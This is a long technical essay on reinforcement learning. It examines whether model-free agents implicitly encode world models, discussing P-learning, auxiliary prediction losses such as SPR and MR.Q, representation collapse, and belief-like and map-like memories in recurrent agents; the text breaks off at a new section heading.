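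The theorem covers "almost any reward function", but the exceptions include some of the most common rewards. If the reward for each state were chosen at random, no two states would have exactly the same value, and one goal would be enough to distinguish them all. But the usual reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else gives the same value to states that are equally far from the goal.

Adding a little random noise to the reward solves the problem in theory, but in practice the Q-values also have to be accurate enough to detect the differences. Very small noise produces very small gaps between the columns of M, and if the error in the Q-values can reach half the smallest gap, no method can recover the dynamics in every case.

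Q-values for more goals help an observer infer an environment's dynamics, and more policies or discount factors cannot replace them. Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which the Q-values for one reward leave the dynamics undetermined, even if the observer has them for every policy and discount factor.

The fourth view is therefore compatible with the view that "model-free" classifies algorithms. A table of Q-values for S goals is as large as a full transition model, so an algorithm that learns such a table is not model-free by the memory definition of Strehl and colleagues. A neural network can store the values more compactly. The theorems are more surprising in that case, because one cannot tell in advance from the network's size that the values determine the dynamics.

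### What P-learning extracted from trained agents

In the FourRooms experiments, as in the theorems, more goals were needed as the dynamics became more random. The results in continuous environments go well beyond what the theorems guarantee.

In Reacher, an agent controls a simulated arm with two joints. The state consists of the joints' angles and how fast they are turning. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. The theorem for all-or-nothing rewards, however, requires goals that cover the whole state space. The agent's Q-values were not very accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the model P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012.

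They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals that the original agent had never pursued: reaching a point twice as far out, putting the joints at particular angles, and turning the joints at particular speeds. The new policies were close to optimal in the real environment on all three. The original rewards had depended only on position, so the Q-values must have contained usable information about speeds as well.

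Inaccurate values can yield such an accurate model probably partly because P-learning does not need values that are correct overall. It searches for a model that makes the value of each state agree with the values of the states that follow it, and Q-learning trains for the same kind of agreement. But P-learning also fits a function with its own parameters, so some of the model's accuracy may come from the extraction itself. For example, a bias toward smooth dynamics would help with a robot arm.

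The same question applies to the results for MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four goals about position and another on four goals about velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. That may be right, but the errors the models share could also come from the method used to extract both. Extracting models from untrained or badly trained agents would help separate these explanations.

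Variation in the quality of the Reacher agents provides some evidence of this kind. Letcher and colleagues trained networks of different widths and depths, with ten runs for each. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so better agents almost always yielded better models. If the accuracy of the extracted models came entirely from the extraction method, the quality of the agent would not matter so much. The correlation does not show that agents performed well because they had good models, since larger networks could have improved the Q-values, which would improve both the returns and the extracted models.

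The paper notes that its theorems do not cover partly observed environments or agents that don't learn Q-values, that its conditions for continuous environments with random transitions are incomplete, and that nobody has tested P-learning in very large finite environments. The results do not cover OpenAI Five, because it sees only part of the game and learned its policy with PPO, which does not need Q-values. The theorem about choices does not apply to it either, because it has no input through which an observer could give it other goals.

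### Does an agent have a model if only an observer can recover it?

An agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. It would be as competent as a perfect planner, and an observer who offered both agents choices about the stuck door would recover the same probability from each. But the table would contain no prediction that pushing will open the door, and the agent would never compare the results of pushing and pulling. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent policy, so it can't be used to distinguish this agent from one that plans.

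The main objection to the fourth view is that the 2024 theorem concerns only behaviour, whereas saying that an agent has a world model is a claim about its internal structure. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* makes this objection and compares the result with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function, but not that they calculate expected utilities. Levine agrees that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model.

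According to the summary, the observer also chooses the variables. Someone could question a doctor about diet and life expectancy, or about blood pressure and stiff arteries, and recover a different causal model each time. If each were literally the model in the doctor's head, the contents of that model would depend on who was asking. The variables the doctor actually uses might match neither model.

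*General agents contain world models* partly answers the comparison with utility theory. Utility theory's theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so they reveal nothing about what the agent has learned. The 2025 theorem gives an algorithm that recovers the true dynamics of the environment. The algorithm receives no data from the environment, so, given that the agent is competent, the information must come from the agent's policy. This means the observer did not merely invent a model that fits the behaviour, but it does not show that the information is in a form the agent can use.

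"General agents contain world models" concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents, but its limitations section is more careful than its title or that conclusion. The section says the proof shows that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning, and it makes no deeper claims about what the agent knows. It also explains that the algorithm recovers the actual dynamics, not the agent's own view of them. The algorithm would recover the agent's view if one assumed that the agent acts competently according to its internal model, but that assumes it has one.

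Their most precise formulation is that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. This means that someone with the policy can compute the dynamics to within the stated error, and someone with the dynamics can compute a good policy. Letcher and colleagues use the same phrase for Q-values over a rich enough set of goals.

The phrase is accurate, but it does not answer the objection. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, so it is informationally equivalent to the pair 89 and 97. Someone who has memorised 8,633 may still be unable to name the factors, and the fastest computer might not find the factors of a thousand-digit number. Two things can contain the same information but differ greatly in how easily one can use it. Whether a network can predict what an action will do depends on the form of the information.

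The paper also argues that a capable agent must encode the model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them, but the proof does not establish this. To recover a single probability, the observer has to run the agent on many goals and compare the answers. On any one run, the activations need to contain only enough information to choose an action for that goal. The rest of the information could be spread over thousands of separate runs, or stored in the weights in a form that no simple probe could read. By the standard that Li and colleagues set, the agent would then not represent the model, even though an observer could recover it.

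The theorems still establish that an agent cannot become competent at a wide range of multi-step goals without learning the environment's dynamics, so training has to supply that information somehow. If an environment is too complicated for anyone to learn its dynamics, no training method will produce an agent that is reliably good at everything in it. This does weaken one argument for model-free methods, that they avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works.

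But this doesn't mean designers should prefer explicit models. A model-free agent that acquires the same information may still be easier to train, because nobody has to decide in advance what the model should predict or how to search it, though the agent could be worse at applying what it has learned. In Reacher, planning inside the extracted model achieved goals for which the original agent had no policy. The information was already available from the agent's Q-values, but turning it into behaviour took P-learning and a separate round of training.

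## Whether a prediction loss makes an algorithm model-based

P-learning extracts a model that researchers did not intend to train. In many other agents, researchers deliberately train a model by adding an auxiliary prediction loss to a model-free algorithm such as Q-learning, but never use the model to plan. They still call the algorithm model-free. Whether that is right depends on which of the four views one takes.

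### How one network learns from two losses

A typical agent of this kind has an encoder and two smaller networks, called heads, that both take the encoder's output as their input. For each stored transition, training works like this:

1. The encoder turns the observation s into a list of numbers z, called the latent state.
2. The value head computes Q-values from z. Comparing them with the usual Q-learning target gives an error, L_RL.
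3. The prediction head takes z and the action and predicts, for example, the next reward or the next latent state. Comparing this with what happened gives a second error, L_pred.
4. The algorithm adds the two, L = L_RL + λL_pred, and adjusts every weight to reduce the sum.

Each head's weights affect only one of the errors, so training adjusts them to reduce that error alone. The encoder's weights affect both errors. Suppose the value error alone would raise one encoder weight by 0.02 and the prediction error alone would lower it by 0.03. With λ = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.005.

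To act, the agent runs the encoder and the value head and picks the action with the highest Q-value. An engineer could delete the prediction head after training without changing any of the agent's actions, because that head affects them only by shaping the encoder during training.

The extra loss is useful mainly because rewards are often rare. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that has never reached the exit estimates every value as 0. That estimate matches all its experience, so the value error is zero and gives the encoder no training signal. But every step still produces a new observation to predict. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a benefit of auxiliary tasks, and adds that no theory guarantees they help with the main objective.

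An early example is UNREAL (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2016), which added several heads to a policy gradient agent. One predicted from a few recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Another learned how to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible, which amounts to learning Q-values for made-up rewards. Neither head predicted which state would follow an action, so there is little reason to call UNREAL model-based.

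Self-predictive representations (SPR), from Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, are a harder case. SPR adds a transition network h to a version of Rainbow, the refined DQN. Starting from the current latent state z₀, h predicts the next one from the action, then the one after that from its own prediction, up to five steps ahead:

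ẑ₁ = h(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = h(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on

By Sutton and Barto's broad definition, h is a model. SPR never uses it to choose an action or to generate experience.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SPR on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each, a little under two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert, its median score was 0.415, 55% better than the previous best. Some of this score came from randomly shifting and recolouring the images during training. Without those changes, SPR did about as well as the previous best method, which used them.

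SPR predicts latent states rather than images. The usual reason, given in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), is that a network trained to predict images also has to encode irrelevant details, such as the picture on the television in the robot's room. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding up to 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated faster than agents that predicted the next latent state. But predicting observations worked better in 20 small gridworlds with rare rewards and clean observations. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains its value network on both kinds of prediction.

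### Why the latent loss could collapse

If f is the encoder and h the predictor, the simplest latent loss is

L = ‖h(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖²

The network produces both the prediction and the target. If f gives every state the same latent state c, and h always outputs c, the loss is zero and the latent states contain no information. Q-learning does not have this problem because the environment supplies the rewards, so the network cannot reduce its error by changing them. The features that Jajoo and colleagues trained drifted towards this kind of collapse until a penalty kept them distinct.

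SPR has no such penalty. It computes the target f(s′) with a second copy of the encoder, which gradient descent does not adjust and whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Other methods use the current encoder but treat its output for s′ as a fixed number during the update. Both are called stop-gradient targets. If f(s) is 1, f(s′) is 3 and h leaves its input unchanged, an ordinary gradient step would raise the 1 and lower the 3. With a stop-gradient target, the step only raises the 1. Moving every state's features towards those of the next state could still make them all the same, so it is not obvious that a stop-gradient target is enough.

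Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a stop-gradient target is enough to keep the features from collapsing in a simplified setting. The environment has finitely many states, the policy is fixed, and learning proceeds in infinitely small steps. The features form a table Φ with a row for each state and a column for each feature, and the predictor is linear and always the best one for the current features. Under these conditions, ΦᵀΦ never changes. Its entries are the dot products of the columns, so the columns' lengths and the angles between them stay fixed. The columns can rotate together, but they cannot shrink to zero or merge.

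The proof uses the fact that the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with the features it predicts from, since otherwise a better predictor would exist. The update to Φ is built from these errors, so it is always at right angles to every column of Φ. A point that always moves at right angles to its direction from the origin stays at the same distance from the origin. When Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the columns began to align.

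The theorem allows a single feature to become constant, because any constant is perfectly predictable. But two features that start at right angles to each other cannot both become constant.

Features that survive can carry information about the dynamics. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and changes room with probability 0.9 at each step. A feature that is 1 in one room and −1 in the other has an expected next value of −0.8 times its current value, since 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. One can therefore calculate how often the agent changes rooms from the predictor's weight of −0.8. Tang and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, a measure of how much the features capture about the transition matrix never decreases during training. One assumption is that moving from any state to another is as likely as moving back, which is false when some moves are hard to reverse, such as falling off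 a table. They also do not prove that training reaches the most informative features.

Practical methods make a separate prediction for each action. This matters when one action multiplies a feature by 0.8 and another multiplies it by −0.8. If the agent takes both equally often, the average multiplier is 0, and a loss that ignores actions treats the feature as unpredictable. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a loss with separate predictions favours features of this kind, and agents trained with that loss did better overall in the paper's tests.

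Ni and colleagues extend the theorem about collapse to predictors that use actions and to environments the agent only partly observes. In their experiments with simulated robots, letting gradients flow into the target reduced the number of independent directions in the latent states, and returns fell too. The proofs cover only linear networks trained on the prediction loss alone, so for a deep network that also learns values, the evidence is experimental.

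Another theorem of theirs bears directly on the label. If the Q-values are correct and the latent predictions are accurate, they determine the expected reward:

R(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[ max Q(z′,a′) ]

With γ = 0.9, if an action has a Q-value of 2.8 and leads to a latent state whose best action has a Q-value of 2, its immediate reward must be 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1. SPR never learns to predict rewards, but to the extent that its Q-values and latent predictions are accurate, it contains everything needed for planning.

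### When rolling out a model gives the same values

In one setting, planning would not change the values of an agent that has a model but never plans with it.

Take a fixed policy and a value function that is a weighted sum of features, Q(s,a) = z·w, where z now lists features of the state and the action together. Temporal-difference learning adjusts w until it no longer finds a systematic difference between each value and the reward plus the discounted next value. A model-based learner can instead fit weights w_r that predict the reward from z, and a matrix W that predicts the next features. It then rolls this model forward:

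w = w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …

Parr and colleagues showed in 2008 that both methods reach the same weights. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) restates the result with a proof.

For example, suppose there is one feature, it halves at every step, the reward equals the feature, and γ is 0.9. The fitted model has w_r = 1 and W = 0.5, so rolling it forward from a feature value of 1 gives 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Temporal-difference learning needs a w that makes the value equal the reward plus 0.9 times the next value, so w = 1 + 0.45w, which also gives 1/0.55. If w starts at 0 and each update moves all the way to its target, the estimates are 1, 1.45 and 1.65, the same values the model gives when rolled out for one, two and three steps.

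The general proof uses the same idea. Let Z list the features of all the state-action pairs in the data, Z′ the features that followed, and R the rewards. The least-squares fits satisfy ZᵀZw_r = ZᵀR and ZᵀZW = ZᵀZ′. The rolled-out weights satisfy w = w_r + γWw, and multiplying this by ZᵀZ gives

Zᵀ(R + γZ′w − Zw) = 0

The bracket contains the temporal-difference errors, and temporal-difference learning stops changing w when this equation is satisfied. The result holds even when the features are poor, but both methods then give the same wrong values.

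A second theorem shows that the largest error in the values is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of two terms, one for the model's worst error in predicting the reward and one for its worst error in predicting the next features. If γ is 0.99, the next features are perfectly predictable and the reward prediction is never off by more than 0.01, then no value is off by more than 1. Features that make rewards and future features easy to predict linearly are therefore good for learning values, even if the agent discards the predictions.

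A model can still be useful despite this equivalence. If the reward in the example becomes three times the feature, the model-based learner changes w_r to 3 and immediately gets a value of 5.45, much as an agent with successor features would. The temporal-difference learner has to learn the new value starting from 1.82. The theorem also compares values for one fixed policy, while the main use of planning is to find a better policy.

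### MR.Q

Fujimoto and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called MR.Q ("model-based representations for Q-learning"). They hypothesize that model-based methods do well because of the features they learn while learning the model, and that the model itself matters less.

MR.Q has a state encoder, which computes z_s from the observation, and a second encoder, which combines z_s with an action to give z_sa. Each of these is a list of 512 numbers. From z_sa, a single linear layer predicts the next z_s, the reward and whether the episode ends. Training rolls the predictions forward for five steps along a stored sequence of actions and adds up three losses:

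- **Dynamics:** the squared difference between the predicted z_s and the one that a stop-gradient copy of the encoder computes from the real next observation, with weight 1.
- **Reward:** the error in predicting which of 65 ranges the reward falls into, with weight 0.1. Using ranges instead of a single number helps when rewards are rare or vary greatly in size.
- **Termination:** the squared error in predicting whether the episode ends, with weight 0.1.

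In MR.Q, unlike in SPR, the value error does not train the encoders, so they learn only from prediction. A value network learns from z_sa and a policy network learns from z_s, with updates based on TD3, a standard model-free method. MR.Q needs only the state encoder and the policy network to act.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments with the same hyperparameters throughout: 5 Gym robot locomotion tasks, 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with measurements such as joint angles as input, the same 28 tasks with images as input, and 57 Atari games. The main model-based baselines were DreamerV3, which trains its policy on trajectories simulated by a learned model, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned latent model before acting.

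MR.Q had the highest scores on both versions of the Control Suite. On Gym it came slightly behind TD7, a model-free method that also trains its features by predicting latent states. DreamerV3 scored highest on Atari, using a model with 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q, but did worse than plain TD3 on Gym and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues did not compare MR.Q with TD-MPC2 on Atari.

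The MR.Q paper also reports how changing parts of the algorithm affected its performance. In the paper's table, a difference of 1 corresponds to TD3's score on Gym, 1,000 points of reward on the Control Suite, and the human score on Atari.

| Change | Gym | Control Suite, measurements | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction losses, encoder learns from value errors | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
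| No stop-gradient copy for the target | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Non-linear predictor | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Predictions for one step instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

The prediction losses clearly help, though much less on the Control Suite with images than on Atari. On most benchmarks, removing the stop-gradient copy hurts performance at least as much as removing the prediction losses, which fits the theory of collapse. The linear theorem motivated the choice of losses, but they have to be justified by experiment because the theorem does not explain well why MR.Q works. A linear value function does far worse than a non-linear one with the same features.

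### Whether the features explain the success of model-based methods

MR.Q shows that an agent can compete with model-based methods without planning. This does not establish the hypothesis, because MR.Q differs from DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in much more than planning. A direct test would add planning to MR.Q and change nothing else. Fujimoto and colleagues think planning might reliably help only in more complex settings, and cite the Go program AlphaGo.

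Ni and colleagues ran a more direct test. They removed the lookahead and the reward model from ALM(3), an algorithm that uses a latent model to look three steps ahead when it improves its policy. In three of four robot tasks, the simpler agent learned at least as fast as the original. In the fourth, which used a humanoid with 376 numbers in its observations, the original did better. They suggest that the original could use the latent model to work out how small changes in its actions would affect the outcome, which helps most when there is a lot to control.

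Several algorithms from 2026 build on the same idea. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, use losses very similar to MR.Q's and report comparable results on 80 environments. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, note that a predicted latent state can be numerically close to the real one without containing much information about it. Their algorithm, DR.Q, therefore also trains each prediction to match the next state from its own transition more closely than next states from other transitions. Constant features would fail at this because they would make all the next states identical. Over 73 tasks, DR.Q beat MR.Q on every benchmark. It also changes which past transitions the agent replays, and both changes contributed to the improvement.

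In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on 200 tasks at once and compared it with Newt, a recent agent with a learned world model. MR.Q learned faster, and both ended with similar scores. After further training on each of 28 new tasks, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that representation learning, rather than planning, is the main reason such agents scale.

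One of their baselines weakens that conclusion. Plain TD3, with no encoder and no prediction losses, matched or beat Newt in all four task groups where they compared the two, so beating Newt is not good evidence for prediction losses. Their better evidence is that MR.Q outperformed this TD3 agent in three of the four groups, and that PPO improved at all four network sizes they tried when they added predictive features.

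### Tasks where the losses do not help

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies recurrent agents that have to keep track of a hidden state. On two simple tasks, PPO recovered the state from reward without a prediction loss. Adding a loss for predicting the current symbol did not help and could lower the reward.

On a harder task, the agents received an extra signal that revealed a little about the hidden state. They earned a reward of 0.90 with the signal alone and 0.93 with an added loss for predicting it, so most of the improvement over the original task came from the additional information. The prediction loss made a larger difference in conditions unlike those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

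*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that auxiliary tasks had only a small effect on its algorithm, and that the effect grew when the agent had fewer samples. This makes sense if the auxiliary loss mainly helps an encoder learn good features sooner.

Prediction can also compete with the main task for the encoder's capacity. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents trained to predict their own surroundings and what other players would do almost always performed worse than agents without the extra loss. Agents that also predicted their own map did significantly worse than those that predicted only the other players.

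When prediction losses help, predicting states may not be the reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) reports a return of 10,492 for MR.Q with all its losses and 2,987 with none. This comparison makes the losses look more important than they are, because without them nothing trains MR.Q's encoders and their features stay random. Removing only the dynamics loss gave 10,630, and removing only the reward loss gave 10,455, so either loss was enough on this task, where every step has an informative reward.

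### How the four views classify MR.Q

If the label classifies learning algorithms, MR.Q fits neither definition neatly. Unlike a typical model-free algorithm, it learns a model of its latent states, but it rolls the model forward only to measure prediction error, not to compute values or actions. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MR.Q model-free despite its learned dynamics, because it doesn't plan or simulate trajectories. Fujimoto and colleagues also call it model-free, but say it blurs the boundary between model-free and model-based algorithms.

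A reasonable test of whether an algorithm with a prediction loss is model-based is whether it ever updates its values or policy using a state or reward that its model predicted. DreamerV3 does this constantly. MR.Q trains its value and policy networks only on features of states that the agent visited, so by this test it is a model-free algorithm with a prediction loss, and so is SPR.

If the label describes how decisions are made, MR.Q's control is model-free unless its policy network has learned to plan internally, because it goes from observation to features to action without using its predictor. Adding a search over action sequences would make the control model-based, even with the same weights.

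If the categories form a range, MR.Q is somewhere in the middle, but it is hard to say where. It learns to predict the next latent state for each action, which is close to what a full model does, but it makes less use of its predictions than an agent with successor features does.

MR.Q is consistent with the view that capable agents encode a model, but it provides little support for that view because its designers trained the encoders to predict. A low latent loss also does not prove that the features represent the environment, since collapsed features would have a low loss too. Accurate reward predictions are better evidence that the features represent the environment.

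Khetarpal and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that training on a latent loss is equivalent both to fitting a compressed version of the transition matrix and to fitting certain one-step value functions. The same training can therefore be described in either model-based or model-free terms.

Much of this dispute is about words, but the label matters if someone uses it to guess what a network has learned. Ni and colleagues observe that in many classic model-based algorithms, the policy and value networks share no features with the model. The model supplies simulated experience, and the networks that choose the actions learn only from returns. In MR.Q, which is model-free by the test above, the encoder that feeds the policy learns only from prediction. Someone who expected the model-based agent's policy network to contain more information about the dynamics could easily be wrong.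 It would be more reliable to check which losses trained which parts of the network.

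## Whether reward alone teaches a network about its environment's dynamics

MR.Q's encoders contain information about the environment because its designers trained them to predict. OpenAI Five had no prediction loss, yet Raiman and colleagues could predict events from its hidden state. Dota 2 is too complicated for anyone to calculate what an ideal memory of a match would contain, so researchers have turned to smaller environments, where they can calculate this and compare it with the activations of a network trained on reward alone.

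### Why hidden information makes memory useful

An agent that sees the complete state of a Markov decision process needs no memory, because the best action depends only on the current state. Most agents see only part of the state, which makes their environment a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

In a standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the treasure's door and -100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen for an unreliable hint, for a reward of -1. Suppose the hint is right 80% of the time, and the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 between hints.

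The ideal memory for this task is a belief state, the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum over the old states s gives the probability, under the transition model, that the environment has moved to state s′. O(o|s′) is the probability of the observation in state s′, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1.

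Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after a hint of "left". The tiger may then move, which lowers b to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next hint is also "left", the weights for left and right are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, so b rises to 0.592/0.644, or about 0.92. If the next hint is "right", b falls to about 0.42.

Opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 10b − 100(1−b), where b is the probability that this door is safe. The average is −12 after one hint of "left" and about 1 after two. An agent that reacts only to the latest hint can't tell these situations apart, so training on reward favours a network that combines hints over time.

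The update also depends on the dynamics. If the tiger never moved, contradictory hints would cancel out and b would return to 0.5, but because it sometimes moves, the correct value is 0.42. If a network's hidden state tracks b accurately, its weights must reflect the transition probability in some form. But a belief state describes only the present, and a network could update it well without being able to predict the results of an action it isn't taking.

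A belief state is always sufficient for choosing well, but a simpler memory may be enough. In this example, an agent could count matching hints and open a door after two in a row. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) found that recurrence improves Q-learning's policies when information is hidden, but better policies alone don't show what the memory contains.

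### Beliefs in networks that learn values

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, examined the internal activity of recurrent networks trained on two versions of a task that neuroscientists had given to mice. The mouse smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward came on every trial in one version and on 90% of trials in the other.

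In the version with missing rewards, the correct belief changes while the mouse waits. The chance that no reward is coming starts at 0.1. Once half of the rewards would normally have arrived, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, and after 2.8 seconds it is 1.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 units on each version of the task. The networks learned only to estimate value, by temporal differences, and took no actions. The researchers divided the task into 25 hidden states and tested how well a linear function of a network's activity could reproduce the belief for all 25. On new trials, it explained 61% of the variation in beliefs when rewards always came and 67% when some were missing, up from 38% and 41% before training. The training target was a single number at each moment, so the networks' activity had come to match the beliefs more closely than the loss directly required.

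Probe scores are surprisingly high even before training, because a recurrent network with random weights still responds to each input with activity that takes time to fade. This activity contains a record of recent events. Hennig and colleagues found that some carefully initialised random networks allowed good linear estimates of both values and beliefs. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of learning unless researchers compare it with a probe of an untrained network.

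The timing of the activity distinguished trained networks from random ones better. In the version of the task with missing rewards, beliefs return to their resting state 15 time steps after an odour, because no reward comes later than step 14. The activity of the best random networks took around 200 steps to settle after an odour and about as long after a reward. In every trained 50-unit network, activity took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as the correct beliefs do. Every network trained on the version without missing rewards also took longer to settle after an odour than every network trained on the version with them, so the activity depended on the task's rules.

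Networks with only 2 units also learned to estimate value accurately, although beliefs were much harder to read from their activity. A good value estimate therefore does not require a complete belief state. Larger networks developed a fuller one, perhaps because they had more capacity than the task required.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used Q-learning to train five types of recurrent network as agents that also choose actions. In one environment, a sign at the start of a 50-square corridor shows the agent whether to turn up or down at the far crossroads to reach a treasure. Acting well mostly requires remembering the sign. Estimating Q-values also requires knowing the distance to the treasure, because discounting reduces its value from 4 at the crossroads to about 1.5 at the start.

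The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Identifying the agent's state in this maze takes at most 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 achieved the maximum return. Mutual information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other settings.

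In another test, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, which the agent observed with some noise. Over training, the network's memory held more information about the useful variables and less about the irrelevant ones. A loss for predicting observations would have favored tracking both. Learning from reward can therefore produce a more selective memory, which helps with the current task but would be less useful if the reward later depended on the ignored variables.

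Mutual information includes information however hard it is to extract, which makes it weaker evidence that a network represents a model. The researchers estimated it by training another neural network, whereas Li and colleagues would require a simple probe, like the linear one that Hennig and colleagues used.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A belief over 25 states is much simpler than a map of a house. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in 3D copies of real buildings. The agents could sense their position and heading but couldn't see or feel walls. Each agent was an LSTM trained with a version of PPO, and its reward depended mainly on how much closer each step brought it to the goal along the shortest walkable path.

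The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in 18 buildings they had never visited. Their paths were not very direct. They scored 62.9% on a measure that counts a failure as 0 and a success as the shortest path's length divided by the length of the path taken. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

A linear probe of the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent had just hit an obstacle. The agent has no collision sensor, and its current position does not reveal a collision, so it has to compare how far it moved with how far an unobstructed step would have taken it. The probe's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network learned something about the effects of the agent's actions.

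To find out whether the memory also contained the layout, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent finish a route and copied its memory into a new agent at the starting point. They had trained the new agent to use such memories. It scored 85.0% on path efficiency, often skipping detours and sometimes cutting through places where the first agent had never been. It did equally well when going from the goal back to the start.

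The memory accounts for only part of the improvement from 62.9% to 85.0%. New agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same route, scored only about 13 points lower than those with the trained agent's memory. Some of the rest of the improvement may be due to the test, which left out routes that the first agent had failed to complete. The 13-point gain is still large, and it must come from what the trained agent had stored.

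The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network. The decoder had many layers and could learn what houses usually look like, so some of the plan may have come from the decoder rather than the memory. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

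A map of open space is close to a transition model for this task, because whether a step forward succeeds depends on whether the space ahead is open. However, decoders recovered the agent's past positions less accurately on detours that led nowhere than on the rest of its route. Like the networks that ignored irrelevant variables, these agents mainly kept information that helped them reach the goal.

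### Prediction that fills gaps in observation

The blind agents could store a map in any form, which makes the map hard to find. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, made prediction easier to detect by adding a second network that could learn to do it. At each time step, their agent received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it received the second network's output, computed from the previous observation and action. The agent was not told which it had received.

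Training adjusted both networks only to increase the return, using a version of REINFORCE. No loss compared the second network's output with the real observation, so if misleading outputs had earned more reward, training would have favoured them.

In one task, agents had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. They could do this when they saw only 10% of the real observations, and they succeeded about half of the time when they saw 5%. To test whether the second network modeled the environment, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real environment, where some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. The transfer worked best with networks from agents that had seen about 3–5% of real observations. When agents saw the environment often, the second network never learned the dynamics because the agents didn't need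 it.

Even the useful models were incomplete. In a gridworld with apples and fires, a typical model correctly predicted how the view would shift when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. The agent could still collect apples by using the moves it could predict. A prediction loss would have penalised errors in all four directions.

The gridworld results also depended on the design of the second network. A convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every position, often learned recognisable shifts of the view. A fully connected network with about nine times as many parameters performed almost as well, but its outputs had no recognisable relation to the next view, and the agent had apparently learned to use them as a code. The memory of an ordinary recurrent network need not look like an observation either, so researchers could easily miss dynamics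 stored in such a form.

### Networks that keep learning with frozen weights

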